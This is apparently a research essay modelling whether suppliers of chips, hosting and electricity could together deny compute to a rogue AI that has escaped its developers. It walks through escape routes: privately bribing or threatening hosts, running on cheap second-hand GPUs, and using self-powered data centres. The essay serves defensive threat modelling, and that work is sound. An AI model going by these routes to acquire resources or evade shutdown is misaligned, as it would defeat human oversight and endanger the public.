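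Refusal also limits growth directly, because each host has limited computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Even at that pace, a rogue AI with 100 H100-equivalents would need more than three years to reach 10,000 and more than six to reach a million. In the uneven example, one of the middling hosts could support it up to 20,000. Beyond that, it would need another host or a much bigger one, so a coalition that failed to prevent the first defection would still have chances to prevent later ones.

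Keeping the AI far behind others sets the highest threshold, and Epoch AI's estimates of what developers use give a scale for it.

| Comparison | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Largest single data centre, September 2024 | 100,000 |
| OpenAI, end of 2023 | 103,000 |
| OpenAI, end of 2024 | 386,000 |
| SpaceXAI, end of 2025 | 615,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs, end of 2025 | 996,000 |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1,190,000 |
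| Google DeepMind, end of 2025 | 1,583,000 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1,743,000 |

The figures for developers are medians with wide margins. Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. The figures cover research, training and serving customers together, so they show what a leading developer has available rather than what a single AI needs.

On this scale, a rogue AI with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have about what OpenAI had at the end of 2023. Epoch AI also lists a data centre of that size, Colossus 1, as the world's largest in September 2024. Epoch AI notes that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. That implies that one such run needs a few tens of thousands, so an average small host could come close to training a model on the scale of the best in early 2023. However, training takes a lot of computing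 power, and an AI that had taken its weights with it would not have to train a model from scratch.

If the coalition wanted to keep the AI below a tenth of OpenAI's end-of-2025 capacity, K would be about 174,000. In the uneven example, the chance that defectors reach that amount is about 7 per cent. Nearly all of that chance comes from the same seven companies.

A threshold defined by comparison with the leaders also has to rise as they grow. Any fixed K becomes easier to reach as the world's stock grows. New capacity has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts shipments of TPUs alone at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. The stock tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were new that year. If sales in 2026 were 2.5 times as large, the stock would reach about 53 million by the end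 of the year.

If each owner's share stayed the same, the chance that defectors reach 100,000 in the uneven example would rise from 8 to 30 per cent, although no host had become less reliable. With equal small hosts it would rise from 10 to 63 per cent, because two hosts would be enough instead of five. If K were a fixed share of the world total, growth would not change the result. An analyst should therefore decide whether the danger comes from a certain amount of computing or from a certain position relative to everybody else.

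### Whether a small foothold is already a failure

One view is that the coalition has lost once a rogue AI is running anywhere. An AI on a dozen chips can copy itself, look for security flaws and write to people who might help it, all without a large data centre. It can also improve its software to get more from the same chips. Karnofsky's argument about a modest amount of safe property supports this view. A foothold would also raise p for the remaining hosts, because the AI could spend its time trying to gain access to them. If this view is right, K is close to zero and most of the capacity calculations don't matter.

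The opposite view is that a small foothold is a nuisance the authorities can contain. The five developers in the table had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents between them, over 600 times as much as a rogue AI with 10,000. Defenders could use some of that capacity to search for the AI and to find security flaws before it does. Gruetzemacher's classification also supports this view, because it places an incident confined to one facility in the mildest class. To become more dangerous, the AI would have to acquire more chips, and large purchases attract attention when chips are scarce.

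The ratio of 600 to one probably overstates the defenders' advantage. Defenders use their chips mostly for other things. OpenAI, for example, split its 2025 capacity about evenly between research and serving customers. Defenders also have many systems to protect, and an attacker needs to find only one that is unprotected. But the first view assumes that a foothold lasts. An AI that quadrupled its computing power every year would gain only 12 per cent in a month, so growth would hardly matter if the authorities usually removed it within that time. If it survived for two years with a host that nobody could reach, it would have 16 times as much computing power.

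The two sides therefore disagree partly about removal time, which exercises and real incidents could help to measure. They also disagree about how much harm an AI can do before it grows, which a quick shutdown would not settle. If a dozen chips were enough to plan and carry out a catastrophic attack within a week, removing the AI in a month would be too slow, and the coalition would need to set the threshold at one defector, even a tiny one. If serious harm required 100,000 H100-equivalents, the coalition could tolerate several small defectors while it dealt with them, and it should concentrate on the few companies that own that many.

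## Combine chips, hosting and electricity

So far, we have assumed that a host that defects has everything it needs to run the rogue AI. But somebody had to make its chips, and usually somebody else has to sell it electricity. Chips, hosting and electricity are separate *layers*, and the AI needs all of them. If one supplier refuses, the AI can try another in the same layer, but a defector in one layer cannot help if every supplier in another layer refuses. For example, a willing host cannot run the AI without electricity.

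### Multiply across layers

The chance that a layer contains at least one defector comes from the same formula as before. If the layers are independent of one another, the chance that every layer contains a defector is the product of the results:

P(every layer has a defector) = ∏ₗ [1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − pₗᵢ)].

Here pₗᵢ is the chance that supplier i in layer l defects. The inner product runs over the suppliers in one layer and the outer product over the layers.

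In the running example, the chance that at least one of the 209 hosts defects is 88 per cent. Now suppose the AI also needs one of three chip makers, each with an invented p of 1 per cent. The chance that at least one chip maker defects is 1 − 0.99³, or 3 per cent, so the chance that the AI gets both a chip maker and a host is 0.878 × 0.030, or 2.6 per cent. Needing a chip maker as well cuts the risk by a factor of more than thirty, even though the hosts are no more reliable than before.

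The combined probability can't exceed that of the layer least likely to include a defector, which here is chip making because it has the fewest suppliers. Raising the number of hosts from 209 to 323 increases it only from 2.6 to 2.9 per cent, while doubling the number of chip makers to six increases it to 5.1 per cent. But a layer with few suppliers is safe only if they are reliable. Three chip makers, each with a 50 per cent chance of defecting, would be as likely to include a defector as the 209 hosts.

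Links between the layers hardly matter in this example, because even perfect correlation could not raise the total above 3 per cent. If one of the three chip makers were also a host, as Google is, and made a single decision for both businesses, the total would be 2.7 per cent. Links matter much more when every layer seems unlikely to contain a willing supplier. With three hosts and three chip makers, the product is 0.09 per cent, but the chance could be as high as 3 per cent if the same event, such as a government order, affected both layers.

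### The few companies that make advanced chips

The chip layer has few suppliers. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes a chokepoint of three companies: ASML, which makes lithography machines for printing circuits onto silicon; TSMC, which manufactures the chips; and Nvidia, which designs them. The high-bandwidth memory that the chips need comes mainly from three more companies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares advanced chips to enriched uranium, as an input that governments can control because few companies can produce it.

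Treating each step as a separate layer can make the probability misleadingly low. If one lithography company, three foundries, three memory makers and 209 hosts each have a 1 per cent chance of serving a rogue AI, the chance that at least one supplier in every layer would do so is less than one in 100,000.

That figure is far too low. A foundry that already has its lithography machines can keep making chips for some time without buying more. Chip makers also seldom deal with the final user. A host buys its chips as an ordinary company, perhaps years before a rogue AI approaches it. A maker that keeps supplying such hosts will eventually, without knowing it, supply one that later defects. Its p is then close to 100 per cent, and the chip layer gives no protection. To keep p at 1 per cent, chip makers would have to refuse every host that might later defect, which could mean most of their customers.

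Better tracking would let chip makers refuse fewer hosts. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments keep inventories of advanced chips, report suspicious shipments to their allies, add location features to the chips' built-in software and check that owners scrap obsolete chips. These measures could help a chip maker cut off a host soon after it defected, but they would not recover the chips the host already had.

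Counting chip makers, like counting hosts, leaves out how large each one is. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China's production of AI chips in 2025 was only 1 to 4 per cent of America's, but the world added about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. If nearly all of them were American, Chinese production would be about 130,000 to 520,000, which is above the 100,000 threshold in the previous section.

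A rogue AI would probably struggle to replace the chip makers itself. In his debate with Cotra, Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects AI systems to learn such work much sooner. If Lee is right, chip supply will constrain a rogue AI for a long time, but only once it needs new chips.

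### Chips that already exist

Companies had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and these will keep working whatever the chip makers decide. An AI looking for a host this year can use them, so we can leave the chip layer out of the calculation, and the chance rises from 2.6 back to 88 per cent.

Refusing to sell new chips would limit the AI's growth well before it stopped the AI from running. In the example, an average small host has 24,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.12 per cent of the world's stock. If the stock grew to 53 million and that host could buy no more chips, its share would fall to 0.05 per cent even if all its chips kept working. This would help a coalition that wanted to keep the AI far behind its rivals, but the AI could keep running on the host's existing chips.

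Owners also resell old chips without involving the manufacturers. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes how to run a 70-billion-parameter language model on discarded hardware. According to the paper, Nvidia shipped more than 3 million GPUs to data centres in 2023, and many data centres plan to replace their GPUs after about three years. Chips from 2023 should be reaching the second-hand market around 2026. By March 2026, an Nvidia V100 with 16 gigabytes of memory cost $60 on eBay, and an A100 with 40 gigabytes cost $1,900.

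The model in the previous section, with a terabyte of weights, needed 13 H100s. It would also fit in the memory of 63 V100s, costing less than $4,000, or 25 A100s, costing $47,500. The buyer would still need servers, networking and electricity, and the model would run much more slowly. But to stop the AI from running at all, the coalition would have to include second-hand dealers.

### How long the hardware lasts

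The chip makers' refusal starts to affect operation when the installed chips wear out. Estimates of when that happens range from two to ten years, partly because some describe when chips break and others when they stop being worth running.

Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* reports the view that chips realistically last two or three years. One analyst it quotes, Gil Luria, says that chips lose 85 to 90 per cent of their market value within three to four years and that some burn out. The article also cites a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9 per cent. At that rate, three-quarters of the chips would still work after three years and about half after seven, so the two-to-three-year estimate makes more sense as a forecast of when owners will want better chips.

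Even 9 per cent may be too high for permanent failures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on training its Llama 3 models, counts 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, and attributes 58.7 per cent of them to GPU problems. That is about one GPU problem a year for every ten chips, but an interruption doesn't necessarily mean that a chip has failed permanently. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in a later Meta training job. Rebooting fixed many of the faults, and 37 of the interruptions came from seven machines. Counting every interruption as a destroyed server would wrongly imply that more than half the servers would be lost within a year.

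Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, provides a longer record. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 19,319 GPUs from Titan's older batch. Over nearly seven years, 4,220 of them, or 22 per cent, had a recorded failure. Many failed at around three and a half years, so assuming a constant failure rate is too simple. A chip's position in the machine also affected its chance of failing.

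In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traces the popular claim that chips last "three years at the most" to an anonymous post quoting an unnamed Google employee, apparently from a paid interview. He counters it with the Titan data and two company statements. Google has said that some of its eight-year-old chips were still running at full use, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. He treats executives' statements with some caution, but they are better evidence than the post.

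The operators of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, plan for similar lifetimes. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) reports that the supercomputer's GPUs do intensive work for five or six years and lighter work for several more, and it spreads the environmental impact of making the computing equipment over ten years. However, Jean Zay's H100s date only from 2024, so this experience is with older chips that may have been under less strain. Most of today's chips could probably run for at least five years, which is also the lower end of AI Impacts' estimate.

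Chips become outdated sooner than that. For recent designs, Epoch AI finds a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. A rogue AI that had to rely on old chips might therefore stop being competitive after about four years but keep running for several more.

Keeping old chips running takes work. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two Meta clusters with 24,000 A100s, where automatic checks every five minutes remove faulty servers from service until someone repairs them. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) projects that large systems would need 5 to 20 per cent spare capacity to cope with GPU failures. A host that couldn't buy parts could take them from its dead machines, but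 it would still need technicians.

The damage from failures also depends on what the AI is doing. Salpekar and colleagues found that an ordinary training run on 100,000 GPUs would stop every 18 minutes and take 10 minutes to recover, leaving it productive only 44 per cent of the time. If the AI were running thousands of separate copies instead, one failed server would stop only the copies that used it.

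### Electricity has to reach the right site

Electricity has to arrive continuously and at the defector's own building. Treating power companies as another layer would ignore the second condition. Suppose that each of the 209 hosts has its own power company, and that each host and each company has a 1 per cent chance of serving a rogue AI. The layer formula gives 88 per cent for the hosts and 88 per cent for the power companies, which multiply to 77 per cent. That figure is too high because it includes cases where the only willing power company is in Ohio and the only willing host is in Texas.

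The model should instead match power to each site. Let s be the chance that a defecting host still gets electricity. Each host then becomes a powered defector with probability p × s, and if the sites are independent,

P(at least one powered defector) = 1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ.

With s at 1 per cent, the chance is 2 per cent instead of 77. If power companies refuse half the time, the chance is 65 per cent, the same as if each host were half as likely to defect. Power companies would have to refuse more than 97 per cent of the time to bring the chance down to 5 per cent. These values of s are illustrative, like those of p.

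Several hosts may depend on the same grid operator, which makes their access to electricity less independent. In the extreme case where one operator made a single decision for all 209 hosts and was as likely to refuse as to agree, the chance would be 44 per cent.

A power company can see how much electricity a building uses but not what its computers are doing, so s is close to 100 per cent until investigators identify the host. After that, s depends on whether anyone has the authority and the equipment to cut the power.

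### Who can disconnect a data centre

Colgan and colleagues found that American officials could not quickly and legally cut off an escaped AI's electricity. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, would provide some of the equipment to do this but not the authority. The law firm McGuireWoods explains that the law was passed partly because ERCOT, which operates the state's main grid, could not reduce large customers' power use in an emergency. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* describes the result as a "kill switch" that lets ERCOT disconnect data centres remotely when the grid is under extreme stress.

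The switch is meant for power shortages. According to Utility Dive, large non-critical customers must accept cuts during *firm load shed*, the controlled blackouts that a grid operator orders when supply can't meet demand. A rogue AI in a data centre would not by itself cause such a shortage. The law firm Butler Snow says the duty covers only customers that connected to the high-voltage transmission network after 31 December 2025, so many existing data centres are exempt. But at new sites, utilities must install whatever equipment they need to make the cuts, according to Pillsbury, another law firm. If Texas later gave somebody the authority to disconnect a rogue AI, these sites would already have the hardware.

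Customer size is another limit. The law also sets up a voluntary programme in which customers of 75 megawatts or more reduce their use or switch to backup generators when asked. Boldt, a lawyer at Greenberg Traurig, describes a draft rule on connecting new customers that applies from the same size. Léobet and colleagues' figures imply that Jean Zay's H100s use about 0.8 kilowatts each, including cooling and storage. At that rate, 75 megawatts would run about 93,000 H100s, and 10,000 of them would need 8 megawatts. The 13 H100s that could hold a terabyte model would need about 10 kilowatts, which a small generator could supply.

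Cutting the power at a large site to stop an AI on a few chips would also cut off other customers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it starts running at full capacity, so each day without power would cost its owner more than $6 million. The owner would have good reason to challenge an order to cut the power in court, or to offer to find and isolate the affected machines itself.

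In some countries the government could decide more quickly whether a rogue AI gets electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that officials in the United Arab Emirates can direct state-owned utilities to give AI projects priority. A government with that control could presumably also order a disconnection or forbid one. If it wanted to use the rogue AI, the host and the power company would defect together. In the earlier example of 40 hosts in uncooperative countries, the chance that at least one host defects and keeps its electricity would stay at 33 per cent even if every power company elsewhere refused.

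Other governments might then consider cutting the power from outside. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss how states could stop a rival's dangerous AI project with cyberattacks, and ultimately physical attacks, on power plants and cooling systems. The same methods could work against a host that protected a rogue AI, but the attacker would risk a wider conflict.

### Hosts with their own generators

On-site generation weakens the grid operator's control. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that xAI's Colossus site in Tennessee uses gas turbines with a capacity of about 460 megawatts, and that Meta plans 400 megawatts of on-site generation in Ohio.

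A few hosts that can power themselves can greatly change the result. Suppose that 21 of the 209 hosts can always do so, and that power companies supply a defector among the rest only 1 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one powered defector then rises from 2 to 21 per cent, and the self-powered hosts account for nearly all of that 21 per cent.

But these hosts still have to buy gas, so a pipeline company that refused to supply them would lower s again, unless they had a large store of fuel. Gas plants also need maintenance and usually cost more to run than a grid connection. Most operators see on-site power as temporary while they wait for the grid, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Large turbines now take two to three years or more to arrive. The share of hosts that can power themselves may therefore rise for a few years and then fall.

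The Texas law would at least help the authorities identify them. Butler Snow notes that large customers applying for a connection must disclose whether they have backup generation for at least half their demand. Pillsbury adds that the regulator may require customers that draw power directly from a neighbouring plant to reduce their use when the grid is under stress.

### One year compared with ten

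The table combines the layers over two periods. Each host and each of the three chip makers has a 1 per cent chance of defecting per year, and nobody removes a defector. In the first year, the AI can use existing chips. By the end of ten years, those chips have all worn out, and the AI can continue only if a chip maker has defected. For simplicity, each defecting host either always has electricity or never does.

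| Condition | First year | End of ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips are available | 100% | 26% |
| At least one host has defected | 88% | over 99.9% |
| Chips and a host, power certain | 88% | 26% |
| Chips and a host, power half the time | 65% | 26% |
| Chips and a host, power 1% of the time | 2% | 5% |

In the first year, the chip makers' decision makes no difference, and only refusing power can lower the 88 per cent. Over ten years, at least one host is almost certain to defect, and the chip makers limit the risk to 26 per cent. Refusing power 99 per cent of the time still helps, but less than in the first year, because the AI has ten years to find a host that keeps its power supply.

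The 26 per cent figure depends on chip makers refusing to sell both to the AI and to every host that might serve it, for as long as ten years. That would stop most of the AI industry from growing. If chip makers kept selling to ordinary hosts, chips would be available in both periods, and the last three figures in the right-hand column would be over 99.9, over 99.9 and 18 per cent.

A refusal by the chip makers would be more effective if chips wore out sooner. If all the AI's chips wore out within three years, it would need a chip maker to defect in that time, which has only a 9 per cent chance of happening.

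## Let suppliers respond to rewards and to each other

In every calculation so far, a host's chance of defecting stays the same regardless of how much the AI offers or what the other hosts do. That may be reasonable for hosts that the AI deceives or breaks into. But a willing host compares what it could gain with what it could lose, and both may depend on how many other hosts face the same choice. Game theory has several models of such choices, and in some of them, adding hosts lowers the risk that at least one will defect.

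### The cheapest supplier

Suppose each host has a minimum price for serving the AI, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most any host would demand. Suppose also that each host's minimum is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, independently of the others. If the AI offers every host a price y, each accepts with probability y, so y replaces p in the original formula. Offering 0.01 to each of 209 hosts gives the same 88 per cent chance as before that at least one accepts, and doubling the offer raises that chance to 99 per cent.

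The cheapest host wants more than y with probability (1 − y)ⁿ. Adding up that probability over all prices gives the average lowest price:

E(lowest price) = ∫₀¹ (1 − y)ⁿ dy = 1/(n + 1).

On average, the cheapest of five hosts would want one sixth of the maximum, and the cheapest of 209 would want 1/210 of it. If the maximum were $1 billion, an invented figure, those amounts would be about $167 million and $4.8 million. Buying several of the 209 hosts would still be fairly cheap, since the fifth cheapest would want about $24 million.

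These low prices depend on the assumption that some hosts would defect for almost nothing. If no host would accept less than half the maximum price, the cheapest of the 209 would cost slightly more than half. If nine in ten hosts refused at any price, only 21 would be left to bribe, and the average lowest price would be 1/22 of the maximum, nearly ten times as high.

The AI would also have to find the cheapest host, and each host it approaches might report it. Suppose it offers 0.01 to one host after another, each has a 1 per cent chance of accepting, and a tenth of those that refuse alert the authorities, who end the search. The chance that it finds a willing host before it is reported is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1), or 9 per cent, compared with 88 per cent if no host reported it. More hosts would hardly help, because a report would probably end the search long before the AI had tried all 209.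 Offering ten times as much would raise the chance to 53 per cent.

### When defectors share a reward

Now suppose the AI announces a total reward R, which all defectors will split equally. Defecting costs each supplier c, for instance in lost customers. The suppliers decide at the same time, and those that refuse gain and lose nothing.

Let x be the chance that each supplier defects. The AI pays out R if anybody defects, so it pays R × [1 − (1 − x)ⁿ] on average. Dividing this by nx, the average number of defectors, gives what a defector can expect to receive. If it were more than c, every supplier would want to defect, and if it were less, none would. In a symmetric *equilibrium*, where all suppliers behave alike and none can do better by changing its own behaviour, x must therefore satisfy

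R × [1 − (1 − x)ⁿ] / (nx) = c,

unless R/n is at least c, in which case everyone defects. The same expression appears in work by Chen, Gross and Dieckmann (2013), in *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas*, who studied how a shared reward could encourage people to contribute to a public good. Rearranging it gives the chance of at least one defector, 1 − (1 − x)ⁿ = nxc/R.

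| Suppliers | c/R = 0.1 | c/R = 0.5 | c/R = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| 5 | 100% | 89% | 24% |
| 10 | 100% | 84% | 21% |
| 209 | over 99.9% | 80% | 19% |

The risk that at least one supplier defects falls as the number of suppliers grows. A single supplier would keep the whole reward, so it defects whenever the reward R exceeds the cost c. With two suppliers and c at half of R, both defect, because even half the reward covers the cost. With five, each defects with a chance of 36 per cent, which makes the total risk 89 per cent. With ten, each supplier expects to share with more rivals, so its chance of defecting drops to 17 per cent and the total risk falls to 84 per cent. If each supplier's chance had stayed at 36 per cent, the total risk would have risen to 99 per cent.

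However, the risk levels off well above zero. If c is half of R, it stays at about 80 per cent even with very many suppliers. For the risk to fall to 5 per cent, the cost of defecting would have to be about 97 per cent of the reward, which no defector could be sure of receiving in full.

The model can apply even though companies don't normally decide such things by chance. Elberfeld and Wolfstetter (1996), in *A Dynamic Model of Bertrand Competition with Entry*, studied firms that must pay to enter a market before they know who else will. A lone entrant earns a monopoly profit, but competition between two or more eliminates it. Each firm knows its own entry cost but is slightly unsure of the others', and it enters if its own cost is low enough. Its choice therefore looks random to its rivals, with almost the same probabilities as if it had chosen at random. Increasing the number of potential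 entrants from two to three raises the chance that nobody enters by up to 10.5 percentage points. Levin and Smith (1994) describe similar random entry in auctions where preparing a bid is expensive.

### The AI can choose how to make its offer

Adding hosts makes defection less attractive only when each host has to guess what the others will do, and a rogue AI would have little reason to keep them guessing. It could approach one host privately and promise it the whole reward. That host would be in the position of the single supplier in the table, and would defect whenever the reward exceeded the cost. The result is therefore not a reason for a coalition to recruit more hosts. A host might report a private offer, but a public announcement could be reported too.

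The coalition is also less likely to hold the longer it has to last. In the repeated version of Elberfeld and Wolfstetter's game, firms that have stayed out can reconsider in each round, but a firm that has entered stays in. If there are many firms and entry costs half the lasting value of a monopoly, the chance that nobody enters is about 50 per cent in any one round but only 3 per cent over five rounds.

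The suppliers must also be alike. Thomas (1999), in *The Effect of Asymmetric Entry Costs on Bertrand Competition*, gave firms different entry costs and found that adding a firm whose entry cost is low enough to push out a higher-cost one makes it less likely that nobody enters. In a second version of the model, firms set prices without seeing who else has entered. If all their entry costs differ, even slightly, the firm with the lowest cost certainly enters, the one with the second lowest may enter, and the rest stay out. Hosts differ greatly in their finances and legal exposure, so the host with the least to lose may well expect to be the one that defects.

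Doubt about payment helps the coalition more reliably. A host could not sue a rogue AI that broke its promise, and a larger reward is more likely to depend on something the AI can deliver only later. In the shared-reward game with 209 suppliers and c at half of R, the risk would fall from 80 to 58 per cent if hosts thought they had a three-in-four chance of being paid. If they thought the chance was below one half, nobody would defect. The AI could avoid this problem by paying in advance if it already had the money.

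### Hoping that somebody else will do it

A rogue AI might instead threaten to attack every host until one of them agreed to run it. All the hosts would then benefit if somebody gave in, but each would rather it were somebody else. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, introduced the standard model of this situation, in which a single volunteer is enough to benefit a whole group. Let b be the benefit to each member and c the volunteer's cost. A member is indifferent between volunteering and waiting if

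b − c = b × [1 − (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹],

because waiting pays only if at least one of the other n − 1 members volunteers. Solving for x gives

P(at least one volunteer) = 1 − (c/b)^(n/(n − 1)).

Elberfeld and Wolfstetter's market has the same formula, with monopoly profit in place of b. If c is half of b, the chance that at least one person volunteers is 75 per cent in a group of two and 58 per cent in a group of five, and it approaches 50 per cent in very large groups. The chance falls as the group grows because each member relies more on the others. Unlike the shared reward, the benefit doesn't shrink when more people volunteer.

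Experiments confirm only half of this. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but that larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer, contrary to the theory. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, tested much larger groups, with 648 participants in Amsterdam and Valencia each deciding once. The benefit was 10 euros, and volunteering cost either 5 or 8. The table compares the results at the 5-euro cost with the formula's predictions.

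| Group size | Volunteers predicted | Volunteers observed | Chance of at least one predicted | Groups with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 31% | 65% | 67% |
| 15 | 5% | 20% | 52% | 6 of 6 |
| 39 | 2% | 23% | 51% | 1 of 1 |
| 103 | 0.7% | 21% | 50% | 1 of 1 |

The theory predicts behavior well in groups of three but badly in larger ones. Every group of 15 or more had a volunteer, even when volunteering cost more. There were only two groups of 39 and two of about 100, but the individual choices are stronger evidence than the group outcomes, since people in the largest low-cost group volunteered about thirty times as often as predicted.

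Goeree and colleagues explain the pattern by adding noise, so that people sometimes choose the option that pays them less. In the shared-reward game with 209 suppliers and c at half of R, the model without noise predicts that each supplier will defect with a probability of only 0.76 per cent. If each also had a 2 per cent chance of defecting by mistake, nobody would defect on purpose, because the expected share would be too small, but the chance of at least one defector would be 98.5 per cent. Any minimum error rate that doesn't fall as the group grows brings back the original formula, in which more suppliers mean more risk. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) adds that if people can reduce their mistakes by making an effort, a larger group can be either more or less likely to produce a volunteer.

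Some participants may have volunteered because they liked helping strangers, a motive that a host giving in to blackmail doesn't have. The experiments are therefore better evidence about people who might report a defector than about defectors. Employees, neighbouring companies and customers may notice something wrong at a host and hope that somebody else will call the authorities. The experiments suggest that more witnesses would make a report more likely, whereas the formula implies the opposite.

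Diekmann later showed that when players are unequal, those who lose least by volunteering do so least often in the mixed equilibrium, because the others must be indifferent between volunteering and not. He called this result "very paradoxical" and doubted that real people would behave that way. A coalition therefore shouldn't rely on its weakest members being the least likely to give in.

### When one defection leads to another

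Hosts may also find it easier to defect once another host has. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this with a *threshold model*, in which each person joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined. Suppose one of the 209 hosts would defect before anyone else had, another after one defection, a third after two, and so on up to 208. The first defection sets off the second, and eventually all 209 hosts defect. But if the host with a threshold of one had a threshold of two instead, the first host would still defect and nobody would follow. The average threshold is almost the same in both cases, so a survey of hosts' general attitudes could easily miss the difference.

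Defecting could be less risky once another supplier has done it, because the authorities might be unable to punish many hosts at once and the second defector could learn from the first how to hide. Weesie and Franzen studied a volunteer's dilemma in which volunteers share the cost equally. Each person then volunteers more often, but the theory still predicts that larger groups are less likely to produce at least one volunteer. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) assumes that the cost falls much faster, exponentially with the number of volunteers. If the initial cost is low enough, adding players can then make at least one volunteer more likely.

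Expectations can start a cascade even before anybody defects. LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, modelled whether AI researchers would keep to ethical rules when doing so is costly and everyone may suffer if too few comply. In their simulations, cooperation did best in small groups, where it cost little and people thought failure very risky. If success requires everybody to comply, as it does when one defector can defeat a refusal, then refusing is worthwhile for a host only if

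(chance that all the others refuse) × (expected loss if the refusal fails) > cost of refusing.

Suppose a host expects to lose half its wealth if the refusal fails, and refusing means giving up a payment worth a tenth of its wealth. It thinks each other host has a 99 per cent chance of refusing. Among three hosts, the left side is 0.98 × 0.5, or 0.49, which is more than 0.1, so the host refuses. Among 209, it is 0.12 × 0.5, or 0.06, which is less than 0.1, so the host defects, because another host will probably defect anyway. If all the others reason the same way, the 99 per cent estimate was too high. A larger group is more likely to fail in this game because the hosts all suffer the same harm. The shared-reward game has the reverse result because the hosts must divide a prize.

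Cascades affect the number of defectors far more than the chance that anyone defects. Suppose each host has a 1 per cent chance of defecting unprompted and, if any host does, each remaining host has a further 2 per cent chance of following. The chance of at least one defector is still 88 per cent, but the chance of five or more rises from 6 to 70 per cent. A cascade adds to the defections that would have happened anyway, whereas the correlated models kept each host's total chance at 1 per cent.

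### Punishing defectors

The first defection could instead discourage others if the authorities visibly punished it. If the punishment frightened every other host into refusing, the chance of two or more defectors in the running example would fall from 62 per cent to almost zero. The chance of at least one would remain 88 per cent, because the punishment would come only after the first defection.

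Punishment can deter the first defector only if hosts expect it in advance. Suppose a host could earn R by defecting alone, and defecting already costs it half of that. A fine would have to add an expected loss of R/2 to deter it. If the authorities catch every defector, a fine of R/2 is enough, but it must be R if they catch half and 5R if they catch a tenth. A host close to bankruptcy could not pay that much, so a larger fine would not deter it further. A fine also would not deter a host that expected the AI to take over the courts, or one acting on its own government's orders.

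Research on price collusion shows how far prices can fall when one seller ignores a threat. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, studied N sellers who repeatedly set a price between 0 and 1, with the lowest price winning all the customers. AI pricing agents can keep the price at 1 by threatening to charge nothing forever if anybody undercuts them. If one seller earning no more than the median profit switches to a simple rule that learns from past sales and ignores the threat, the average price falls to at most (ln N + 1)/N, where ln is the natural logarithm. This limit is 52 per cent of the original price with 5 sellers and 3 per cent with 209. If M sellers switch, the limit is M/e^(M − 1), whichever sellers they are, so it is 9 per cent when five switch.

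The formulas don't apply to hosts, because a refusal has no market price that one seller's offer can pull down. But in both cases, threats work only on those who take them into account. An unwitting host doesn't know it is defecting, so it resembles the seller who ignores the threat. Sellers punish an undercutter by cutting their own prices, which gives customers the low prices that the collusion was denying them. If hosts punished a defector in the same way, by serving the AI themselves, they would end the refusal. They would have to punish the defector directly, for example by cutting off its chips or credit.

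Collina and colleagues also found that the price can stay high, no matter how many sellers there are, if the other agents know who has defected and adapt. The equivalent for a withholding coalition would be to identify the defector quickly and keep refusing to serve the AI. That would limit the damage if the AI needed several hosts, but not if one was enough.

Speed of detection also matters for formal agreements between states. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model two powers that have agreed to restrict AI development. Each can keep the agreement, which is worth 1, or secretly break it and start a race. Let W be the value of winning the race, d the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that the first to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing is worth nothing, so neither side gains by cheating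 if

W × (1 − d) × q < 1.

If W is 1.5 and d is 10 per cent, the agreement is stable as long as q is below 74 per cent. If each side could detect cheating immediately, q would be close to 50 per cent, but a long head start could push it above 74 per cent. The values of W and d are the paper's assumptions, and the result is sensitive to both.

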